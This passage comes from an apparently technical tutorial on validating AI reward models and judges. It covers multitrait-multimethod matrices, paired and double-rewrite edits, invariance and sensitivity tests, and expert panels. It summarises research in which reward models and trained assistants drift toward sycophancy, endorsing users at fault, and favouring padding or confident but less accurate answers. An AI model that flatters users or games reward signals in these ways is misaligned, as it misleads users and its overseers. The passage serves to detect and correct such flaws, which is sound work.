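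| All three substantive changes | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Replacing raters with users makes the largest difference. The company could ask both groups a clearer question about the same answers, such as whether each mentions the main risk, and train a new pair of reward models on the replies. If these models also disagree, the company should suspect its data collection or training. If the two models agree well, both groups can provide usable data, and the problem is probably specific to "help".

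The company could then give both groups the definition from its written claim, including the instruction to consider the risks and alternatives, and collect their judgments of help again. A large rise in agreement would suggest that the original question was too vague. If agreement stays low, users and raters may want different things from advice. More data from raters would not resolve that difference, and the company's claim already gives priority to users.

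## Separating the intended value from related ones

Suppose the company gives users and raters its written definition of help, and the two reward models' scores then match closely. Both models could still have learned to score how far an answer agrees with the user. Agreeable answers are often helpful, so this error would be easy to miss. To test for discriminant validity, the company must measure agreement with the user as well as help, and check that it can tell the two apart.

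### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske observed that every score reflects both a construct and the method used to measure it. Their example is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating. In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which seemed far too high. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether clever teachers have good voices or raters let one judgment affect the other.

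Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. ("Trait" is the psychologists' word for the constructs they study in people.) They give four criteria for reading it:

1. Different methods of measuring the same construct should correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different constructs measured by different methods.
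3. They should also be higher than the ones between different constructs measured by the same method.
4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. Most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske examined failed the third criterion, because the method usually affected scores more than the construct did.

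### A matrix for the advice assistant

The company already has a reward model for helpfulness. To measure agreement, it asks raters which answer in each pair agrees more with what the user already wants, and trains a second reward model on their choices. It also shows each of 400 users two answers to a question that user asked. A week later, it asks them how much each answer helped and how much each agreed with them. Since reward scores can't be compared across questions, the company uses the difference between the two answers' scores.

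The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Reward model: helpfulness | Reward model: agreement | Survey: helpfulness | Survey: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: helpfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Reward model: agreement | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Survey: helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.60) | |
| Survey: agreement | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.60) |

Convergence looks acceptable. The two measures of helpfulness correlate at 0.45 and the two measures of agreement at 0.50, both clearly above zero in a sample of 400. A company that calculated only these two correlations might well report that users' experience supports its reward model.

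The second criterion is barely met. The helpfulness score correlates at 0.45 with users' reports of help, but also at 0.40 with their reports of agreement. The gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and a gap that small would need about 1,600 questions to be statistically significant.

The third criterion fails because the two reward models correlate at 0.70, well above both 0.45 and 0.50. The agreement score predicts an answer's helpfulness score much better than the user's own report of help does. The survey does not have this problem, since its two questions correlate at only 0.30. Users seem able to distinguish help from agreement, so the company should look for the fault in its reward models or in the raters' choices they learned from. If raters nearly always picked the same answer for both questions, they probably confused the two. If they often picked different answers, the training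 is a more likely cause.

The fourth criterion needs at least three constructs, since two constructs give only one correlation per method and therefore no pattern to compare.

Real data can look much like this. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1956 study of 166 people by G. D. Mayo, which measured intelligence and effort by both peer ratings and objective measures. Peer-rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, but it correlated just as strongly with measured effort. The two peer ratings correlated with each other at 0.66, and the two objective measures at only 0.10.

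### Benchmarks that share a format

A full matrix requires measuring every construct with every method, and developers of AI benchmarks have not coordinated their tests to do this. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that sorts nine existing measures of language models by construct and method. In the study of 56 benchmarks described earlier, Desai and colleagues instead adapted the criteria to existing tests. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning or bias, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of models. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the answer format distorted the results.

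Among safety benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Two developers who picked different bias benchmarks could therefore get very different rankings. Capability benchmarks correlated well, but correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as strong as those within each group, so the two labels did not identify separate abilities.

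Desai and colleagues found that one benchmark's gender and race sections rank models more alike than two tests of gender bias do, which suggests that the benchmarks don't measure racial and gender bias as separate things. Shared format explained part of this pattern. The researchers also examined benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. When they defined format only by whether a language model scored the benchmark, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. These estimates are rough because not every concept has been tested in every format, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

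The researchers also tested individual benchmarks. BBQ was the bias test that ranked models more like reasoning tests did, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In BBQ, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

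Scores on a second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, also correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by a similar margin. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on BBQ because the researchers chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlations they used to test it, whereas their BBQ hypothesis came from earlier work.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may raise scores on many benchmarks. This might explain why BBQ resembles reasoning tests. But if high BBQ accuracy mostly reflects general ability, a developer should not read it as evidence of low bias.

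### Warmth and endorsement

Measures of agreement with the user can have the same fault. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to be empathetic by having it talk with simulated users and rewarding it according to their emotional reactions. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model was not told which ones. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%.

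They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters judged to be at fault. That rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. It rose by 11 points for posters who explicitly asked for honesty, almost as much as the 13 points for those who did not.

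The model endorsed more authors whether or not they were at fault, so it had become more willing to endorse everyone and had not lost the ability to tell who was at fault.

Standard measures did not detect this change. Endorsement of authors at fault rose by 6 to 25 points in the trained models, while their scores on the validation measure of ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, changed by between −8 and +2 points. That measure counts most warm replies as validating even if they also tell the author what they did wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it measures warmth rather than endorsement. The main model's scores on SycophancyEval stayed within about 4 points of the original, and scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of empathy, showed no relation to the share of validation-seeking users.

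Zhang and colleagues also checked that their own measure was not just detecting warmth. Two people labelled 150 replies, 52 of which were warm but named the author's fault. The language-model judges counted only 7 of those 52 as endorsements. The study is limited because the training users were simulated, the main experiments used one family of models, and a forum's verdict is not ground truth about who was wrong. But the standard measures failed on the same models whose rate of endorsement had clearly risen.

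The advice company's agreement measure would have the same weakness if raters took "agrees with the user" to mean "is kind to the user". The company could add warmth to the matrix as a third construct, which would also let it apply the fourth criterion.

Two recent instruments are designed to make such distinctions. *FIGS* (2026) scores conversations separately for sycophancy and for "calibrated validation", which penalises replies that are generic or distort what the user shared. Its language-model judge agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another. But the same judge gives both scores, so one overall judgement of a conversation could influence both. Checking for this would require a second scoring method. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) assessed discriminant validity by comparing two chatbots, one manipulated to be more sycophantic than the other. A difference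 in their scores shows that the scale responds to sycophancy, but testing whether it also responds to warmth would require a chatbot that is warm but candid.

### Choosing methods that differ enough

The result also depends on which methods the company compares. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 language models a 300-item questionnaire about their own behaviour, with items such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. All five were highly reliable, with coefficients of at least 0.93.

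Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. Three language models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the judges agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The clearest failure was guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other quality but which had a correlation of −0.14 with self-report. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

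Responsiveness is the most relevant scale for the advice company because it resembles helpfulness. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who compared self-reports only with the judges' ratings would have found apparently good convergence. The difference between the correlations was only just significant (p = 0.042) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, so it suggests a possible problem but does not establish one. The difference remained after controlling for the length and formatting of replies.

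Scores on different questionnaires can also correlate as expected without predicting behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated as theory predicts; for example, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that scored higher for sexism or racism tended to show less of that bias in these tasks. All the tests were questionnaires, so the correlations between them may have reflected how the models answer questionnaires.

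Low correlations can also mislead. Contreras compared the five scales with a standard human personality test and found no correlation that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is not good evidence of discriminant validity, because the scales mostly did not measure the models' behaviour, and random numbers would also be unrelated to the personality test. The company should therefore establish convergence before it treats a low correlation as evidence of discriminant validity.

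### When the constructs really are related

Helpfulness and agreement should correlate in the advice company's matrix because users are often right, so a correlation between them may be real. Campbell and Fiske expected related constructs to correlate and recommended also including some that should be unrelated. The company could, for instance, add the formality of an answer. If helpfulness and formality correlated highly in the reward models but not in the survey, the correlation would be unlikely to reflect a real connection.

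The company can also estimate how much overlap to expect from the survey, where help and agreement correlate at 0.30. If the helpfulness score responded only to the help that users report, its correlation with reported agreement should be about 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.14, but it is 0.40. Real overlap therefore explains only part of the relationship, although noise in the survey makes the reward model look worse than it is.

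Even strongly correlated scores may each be useful. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria that were supposed to be distinct. Correlations between the criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, which suggests that they measured only two or three qualities. Yet each criterion added distinct information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt. Adding up the five scores as if they were independent would count some qualities more than once, but dropping a criterion could lead to accepting work that should have been rejected.

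A strong negative correlation is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues present refusal and over-refusal as a success for discriminant validity. Models that refuse dangerous requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, and developers created over-refusal benchmarks because refusal benchmarks could not detect excessive caution. Desai and colleagues found that two separate traits predicted models' answers to the two kinds of benchmark much better than one shared trait did. However, their shared-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship unless one set of scores is reversed, and they describe reversing scores only for benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal and over-refusal could therefore be opposite ends of a single trait, caution. Developers would still need both benchmarks, because using only one would reward models for refusing either everything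 or nothing.

Measures may also converge weakly because the value they measure has several distinct parts. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. If help similarly combines accuracy, clarity and comfort, a sound measure of accuracy may correlate weakly with a sound measure of comfort. The company should then compare two measures of accuracy with each other, and do the same for comfort.

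### Working without a validated standard

Researchers traditionally establish convergent validity by comparing a new test with one that has already been validated. Desai and colleagues note that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been, so they compare each benchmark with all the others that share its label. This avoids relying on a single doubtful standard, but if most bias benchmarks were poor, a good one would do badly in the comparison. Desai and colleagues treat a poor result as a reason to inspect a benchmark's questions, as they did with BBQ.

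The matrix does not need a perfect standard either, because it compares correlations with one another. Campbell and Fiske hoped only for evidence that two measures share something specific to the construct, beyond what their methods have in common. If the methods don't converge, Campbell and Fiske suggest that neither method may work, one may measure something else, or the construct may not be a single thing.

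They also warned that discrimination is never complete. Even if the advice company could show that its helpfulness score is distinct from agreement and warmth, a later study might find that the score mostly measures confidence. The company should therefore test the confounds it considers most likely first and limit its claim to those it has tested.

### Noise and factor models

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the original criteria: the correlations include measurement error, the criteria have no formal significance tests, and the line between construct and method is often unclear.

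Measurement error affects the advice company's matrix because the survey is much noisier than the reward models. The correction for unreliability described earlier raises the correlation between the two measures of helpfulness to 0.45 / √(0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61, and that between the two measures of agreement to 0.68. The correlation between the two reward models rises only to 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78. The third criterion still fails, but by less than it did with the raw correlations.

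The correction also gives a fairer estimate of the overlap between help and agreement. Their correlation in the survey rises to 0.50, so real overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.31 (0.61 × 0.50) between the helpfulness score and reported agreement. The corrected correlation is 0.54, well above that.

*Factor models* go further by estimating the influence of construct and method separately. In the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea, each score is a sum:

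score = a · construct + b · method + error.

The statistician estimates a and b for every score, along with the correlations between constructs and between methods. For the advice company, a large b would mean a score depended heavily on the method.

The company can't fit this model to its present data. With two constructs and two methods, the model has 14 unknowns (eight weights, two correlations and four error terms), but the data supply only ten numbers, the scores' four variances and six correlations. Three constructs and three methods would supply 45 numbers for 33 unknowns. Marsh and colleagues report that the model often fails even then. The calculation may not settle on an answer, or it may produce impossible results such as negative variances, even with simulated data designed to fit the model. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict how methods can affect scores, and experts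 disagree about which version to use.

As a compromise, Marsh and colleagues propose asking several questions about each construct, using the answers to estimate correlations corrected for measurement error, and then testing whether the differences that Campbell and Fiske's criteria require are larger than chance would produce. They applied this method to 18,047 school pupils, measuring five constructs, such as confidence and enjoyment, in each of five school subjects. The average correlation for the same construct in different subjects was 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than for different constructs in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different constructs in the same subject. The 0.04 difference was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but it is too small to count as strong discrimination between constructs.

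In that study, the school subject takes the place of the method, but it is more than a source of error. Marsh and colleagues therefore analyse subjects and constructs in the same way and let researchers decide which to measure. Campbell and Fiske had already pointed out that a response habit one researcher wants to remove may be the trait another wants to study.

Campbell and Fiske declined to offer a summary statistic. They thought researchers should use the matrix to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to define more sharply. For the advice company, the next steps would be to rewrite the raters' question and to collect more pairs in which the less agreeable answer might be the more helpful one. A new matrix would show whether the correlation of 0.70 had fallen. Because it would still consist of correlations, it could not show whether making an answer more agreeable raises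 its helpfulness score. Testing that requires editing individual answers, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

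## Editing one property at a time

Suppose the company finds that answers agreeing with the user score one point higher on average than answers that don't. The agreeable answers may also be longer, better organised or more often right, and any of these could explain the gap. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, warn that such a comparison can show a large effect for a property that has no influence on the reward model. More data of the same kind won't help, because the properties will still occur together.

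A paired edit separates them. The company takes one answer, writes a second version that differs only in how far it agrees with the user, and scores both. Statisticians call the average difference over many answers the *average treatment effect*:

effect = average of [r(answer with the property) − r(same answer without it)].

This directly tests the company's assumption that help is what raises the scores. The company should both add praise to answers that lack it and remove it from answers that have it, since the two edits may change scores by different amounts.

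### Errors in the rewriting

Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to change only one property, but the model often changes others too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6, and its rewritten version, beginning with "Great", scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

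They solve this by rewriting the rewritten version. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with "It", the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, as expected. When the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages moved further from zero, but the estimate from double rewrites hardly changed.

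The method gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property. The first assumption could easily fail for advice. If a rewriter inserts a caveat when it makes an answer less agreeable and drops the caveat when it makes the answer more agreeable, rewriting twice will not cancel the difference. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite quality has no ground truth, so someone has to read the pairs and judge.

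On several leading reward models, simple averages showed a much larger effect of length than double rewrites did. This suggests that some reports of length bias mostly reflect how it was measured.

An edit can also fail to change the intended property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined 529 pairs of reviews in which crowd workers had edited the opinion of the food or service. The sample deliberately included all 89 available pairs in which most readers saw no change in that opinion. Two language models used as checkers rejected 84% of these failed edits, but they also rejected half of the successful ones. This is usually a good tradeoff for a validator, because discarding good edits only costs money, while keeping failed ones makes a reward model look less sensitive than it is.

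### Invariance and sensitivity

Most studies of bias in automated judges use edits that should make no difference, such as changes of layout. Chen and colleagues add edits that should make a difference. They tested language models that judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and they measured two things:

- *Invariance* (S) is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged.
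- *Sensitivity* (R) is the share of meaningful edits that change it.

Restating a claim more formally is a harmless edit, but changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "may improve performance in all basins" is a meaningful one, because the evidence covers only one basin.

Neither number limits the other. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible, since a judge's probability of changing its verdict after a harmless edit can be set independently of its probability of doing so after a meaningful one. Tests showing that a judge ignores length and layout therefore provide no evidence that it would notice a missing warning, no matter how many are run.

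Averaging S and R hides which kind of error a judge makes. Both useless judges just described would average 0.5. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 has the same average as one with 0.65 for both, but the first misses most changes that matter, while the second changes its verdict after about a third of irrelevant edits.

A judge can also raise its R by changing its verdict more readily, but this lowers its S. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each for a graded score, chose a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above, and compared R.

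### Who decides which edits matter

Chen and colleagues used models from three separate families to write, check and judge the edits. They had people decide which edits were meaningful, because if a model decided, the models judging the edits might make the same mistakes. Three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and said whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators gave the intended answer, and they dropped any type of edit on which agreement was below 75%.

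This rule removed both types of edit that made sentences longer. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. After the researchers filtered these out, one annotator still thought that a more precise description strengthened the claim, while the other two almost never did. The measure of invariance therefore uses 96 edits to layout, style and word order, and does not cover length.

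On average, the seven judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of meaningful edits (R = 0.319) and 5.5% of harmless ones (S = 0.945), so they responded to meaning but missed about two-thirds of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.093. All seven are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

The judges were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases (R = 0.383) than when it sounded more certain (R = 0.262). Deleting a hedge changed their verdict only 21% of the time. If an advice assistant's reward model had a similar weakness, the assistant could change "this could work" to "this will work" without lowering its score.

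*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found low sensitivity in a different task. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, received pairs of health answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another small language model wrote the answers, so some of the failures may be that model's errors rather than the judge's.

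### Predicting labels from surface features

Judges' flaws may have gone unnoticed because the usual tests can be partly solved without reading for meaning. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tried them on public sets of preference labels. They report that the predictors recovered 55% to 67% of the labels in five sets. Their detailed results give these figures for only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no pairs to predict.

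| Label set | Pairs predicted from surface features (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

RewardBench tried to stop reward models from scoring higher by preferring long answers. As a result, always picking the shorter answer on it is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench does better because it presents every pair at three levels of style, which makes style a poor guide to the right answer.

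A judge that matches 67% of the votes in MT-Bench may therefore have learned nothing about content. The figures don't show that a judge with a much higher score relies on surface features, or that the voters did. Longer answers may have been better, and Chen and colleagues could not separate that explanation from voters relying on surface features.

### Breaking the link between a value and a habit

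If two properties always occur together in the training data, a system can learn either one. For example, a patient might always choose doctors who explain the options fully, and all of these doctors happen to be family doctors. An assistant could learn to recommend either doctors who explain the options fully or family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates this situation on purpose. It shows a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. In every example, the chosen option combines a value with a surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, while the rejected option combines a different value with the contrasting feature, such as justice with informal language. The test question swaps the surface features, and the model must predict whether the user would choose the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that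 promotes justice.

Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, only 30% of predictions followed the value, and the share was below 50% for every model. Giving more examples made almost no difference. The share rose to 33% when the researchers told the models to follow the deeper value, and fell to 25% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The texts were clear enough, since people who were told which combinations to look for matched them to the right options in 98% of 210 trials.

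Both properties predicted the user's earlier choices perfectly, so a preference for formal language explained them as well as a concern about harm did. The 30% therefore shows which explanation these models favoured, and is not a success rate in the ordinary sense. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a prediction based on the value is not always the reasonable one. The 33% is harder to excuse because the instructions had removed the ambiguity.

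The benchmark tests predictions made from examples in a prompt, not reward models trained on thousands of comparisons, but the company could use the same design. It could train a reward model on pairs in which the more helpful answer is always longer, then test it on pairs in which the more helpful answer is shorter.

### Biases measured with paired edits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied double rewriting to five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each property, three people chose between the two versions in 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The presence of the added property correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

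A strong preference is not always a bias by this standard. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too. Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

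The researchers then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the worse answer also had the unwanted property. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had not favoured these properties more than people did before the training and now favoured them too little. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a gentler correction that labels two answers as tied if they differ only in irrelevant features, which teaches a reward model to ignore those features rather than penalise them.

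*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models. On school maths problems, the models chose between an incorrect answer and a correct one, which was written either concisely or at almost three times the length. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length. Hedging was a problem for all five reward models, whose accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

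Researchers can only edit properties they have thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer outscored another. It tested each reason by adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring answer and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one. Even after training, both edits moved the score as predicted for only about 38% to 48% of the proposed reasons. Some of the edits may have been faulty, but the low rate is a good argument for testing any explanation based only on reading high-scoring answers.

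### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds a length bias might subtract a penalty for length from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this while training a small Llama model. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused both changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without it.

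One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty encourages the model to leave it out. Reward models also tend to favour confident answers. When length stops earning reward, training can reinforce a related feature instead. The experiment used only one small model, but with four training runs at each penalty level.

The problem is difficult to detect in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish between a bias that has disappeared and one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true reward for every answer in the set. The outcome also depends on which answers the model tended to give before training. Their proof describes four starting models trained with the same corrected reward. All four cases have identical test scores, but the correction improves some of the models and harms others.

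To tell the cases apart, a developer has to train on the corrected reward and measure at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough of this evidence. Even a full report would cover only the properties somebody chose to measure. For the same reason, the advice company should repeat its paired edits on answers from the newly trained assistant.

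### Six edits for the advice assistant

The company selects 200 questions in which a user proposes a risky plan and the assistant advises against it. It makes six edits to each answer, rewriting twice so that it always compares two rewritten versions. Readers who cannot see the scores check that each edit made the intended change.

Almost any edit will shift a reward score slightly, so the company decides in advance to treat a change of up to 0.2 points as no change. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that 55 out of 100 raters would prefer the higher-scoring version. The results below are invented.

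| Edit | Expected result | Average change in score | Answers that behaved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the sentences | No change | 0.0 | 94% |
| Turn the paragraphs into a list | No change | +0.1 | 81% |
| Double the length without adding information | No change | +0.5 | 38% |
| Insert a harmful factual error | Fall | −0.9 | 82% |
| Delete the main warning | Fall | −0.3 | 55% |
| Endorse the plan instead of advising against it | Fall | +0.4 | 22% |

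Averaging the first three rows gives S = 0.71, and averaging the last three gives R = 0.53. The original definition of R counts any change of verdict, but the company counts only falls, because otherwise the higher scores for endorsing a risky plan would look like sensitivity.

The separate rows are more useful than either average. The company had said that its claim would be in doubt if padding changed a score as much as removing a warning did, and padding changed it more. If the two effects add, an answer without its warning but twice as long would score 0.2 points higher than the original. The correlations left open whether agreement raises the score by itself. The last row shows that it does for these users, even when it makes the advice worse.

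The company then shows the edited pairs to its raters to find out whether the fault lies with them or with the reward model. If the raters also prefer the endorsement, the reward model has learned their judgment accurately, and more comparisons from the same raters will only reinforce that preference. If they prefer the warning, the reward model has probably learned a shortcut, and the company should add training pairs in which the better answer is shorter and less agreeable.

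### Judgments the method still needs

These tests require someone to judge whether one version of an answer is better than, worse than or as good as another, but not to know an answer's correct score or the correct ranking of all possible answers. For example, Fein and colleagues give a rule for factual questions that anyone who can check the facts can apply. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, with a direct wrong answer last.

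Edits to advice are less straightforward to judge. Deleting a warning about losing all one's savings clearly makes an answer worse, but turning the answer into a list may make it easier to follow, in which case it deserves a higher score. As with a warm tone, the expected result depends on how the company defines help. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone do not fully identify which features are irrelevant.

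Editing one property at a time also doesn't test trade-offs. A reward model could respond correctly to all six edits and still weight clarity too heavily relative to accuracy when two answers differ in both. The company can test some trade-offs by changing two properties together, but people must then decide which version is better overall, which is harder than spotting a missing warning.

The people who classify the edits can be wrong too, and a reward model that shares their mistake will pass the test. If those people disagree about an edit, the test has no expected result for it. Chen and colleagues dropped the edits their annotators disagreed about, but an advice company that did the same might exclude the questions where its users most need good advice.

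## Using expert panels when experts disagree

If the advice company drops every question its annotators dispute, it will never test its reward model on the questions where advice is hardest to give. It could instead appoint an *expert panel*, a group of qualified judges whose combined verdict serves as the reference. Medical researchers do this when no single test can confirm a diagnosis. To evaluate a new memory test, for example, they may ask several specialists to review each patient's history, scans and questionnaires and decide whether the patient has dementia. The researchers then compare the test's results with those decisions.

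*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used expert panels. It found 17 different combinations of first assessment, decision process and way of handling disagreement, and little evidence about which works best. In 83% of the studies, the published report omitted details needed to repeat the procedure. Reporting has remained poor. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 details that researchers should report about such panels, and found that 30 randomly selected studies omitted a third of them on average.

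### Choosing the members

Two-member panels were the most common in the 2013 review (29 of the 63 that gave a size), although two people have no majority when they disagree. Larger panels are also more accurate if the experts' errors are independent. When each expert is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right about 94% of the time. Experts often train together and read the same textbooks, so the real gain is probably smaller. No sample-size calculation exists for panels, as *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (2024) points out. Researchers should therefore report who chose the members and why the panel is the size it is.

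A panel's mix of expertise depends on the question. Fainting can have a cause in the heart or the nervous system, so *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* (2020) used a panel of a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist to establish why patients had fainted. None of the three belonged to the study group.

A user considering quitting a job because of back pain might similarly need a doctor, an employment lawyer and a debt adviser. But the company's claim is about what that user would judge helpful after a week's thought, and none of the three is an expert on that. The company should therefore include some users on the panel, or check the panel's predictions against users' own later judgments.

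### From first ratings to a verdict

Experts can rate separately, meet and discuss, or do both in turn. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* (2015) describes a strict version of separate rating. Three doctors labelled each patient's illness as bacterial, viral, not infectious or indeterminate, without seeing one another's labels, so that a forceful colleague could not sway them. The majority decided the final label.

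In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 51 studies decided in a group meeting and 17 combined individual verdicts. Discussion helps when one expert has noticed a drug interaction that the others missed, but it does harm when junior members defer to a senior one. Recording everyone's rating before the meeting preserves the original disagreement and shows who changed their mind.

The fainting specialists discussed only the cases they had not already agreed on. This saves time, but it means nobody discusses a unanimous mistake. The advice company could add a random sample of unanimous cases to the agenda.

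The *Delphi technique* replaces the meeting with rounds of questionnaires. Members answer separately, receive feedback from the whole group, and answer again. Eijsbroek and colleagues used it to draft their own guideline. They invited 131 people, of whom 27 completed the first round and 20 the second. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7, and an item needed a median of at least 6 to stay. After the first round, the researchers removed one item and reworded 20, and the average rating rose from 6.06 to 6.20.

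Better wording might explain that small rise, but so might the departure of seven participants, if they were less enthusiastic than those who stayed. In other Delphi studies, people may move towards the group's view. The company should compare answers across rounds for the participants who completed every round, and ask anyone who changes a rating to give a reason.

### Hiding the score and recording dissent

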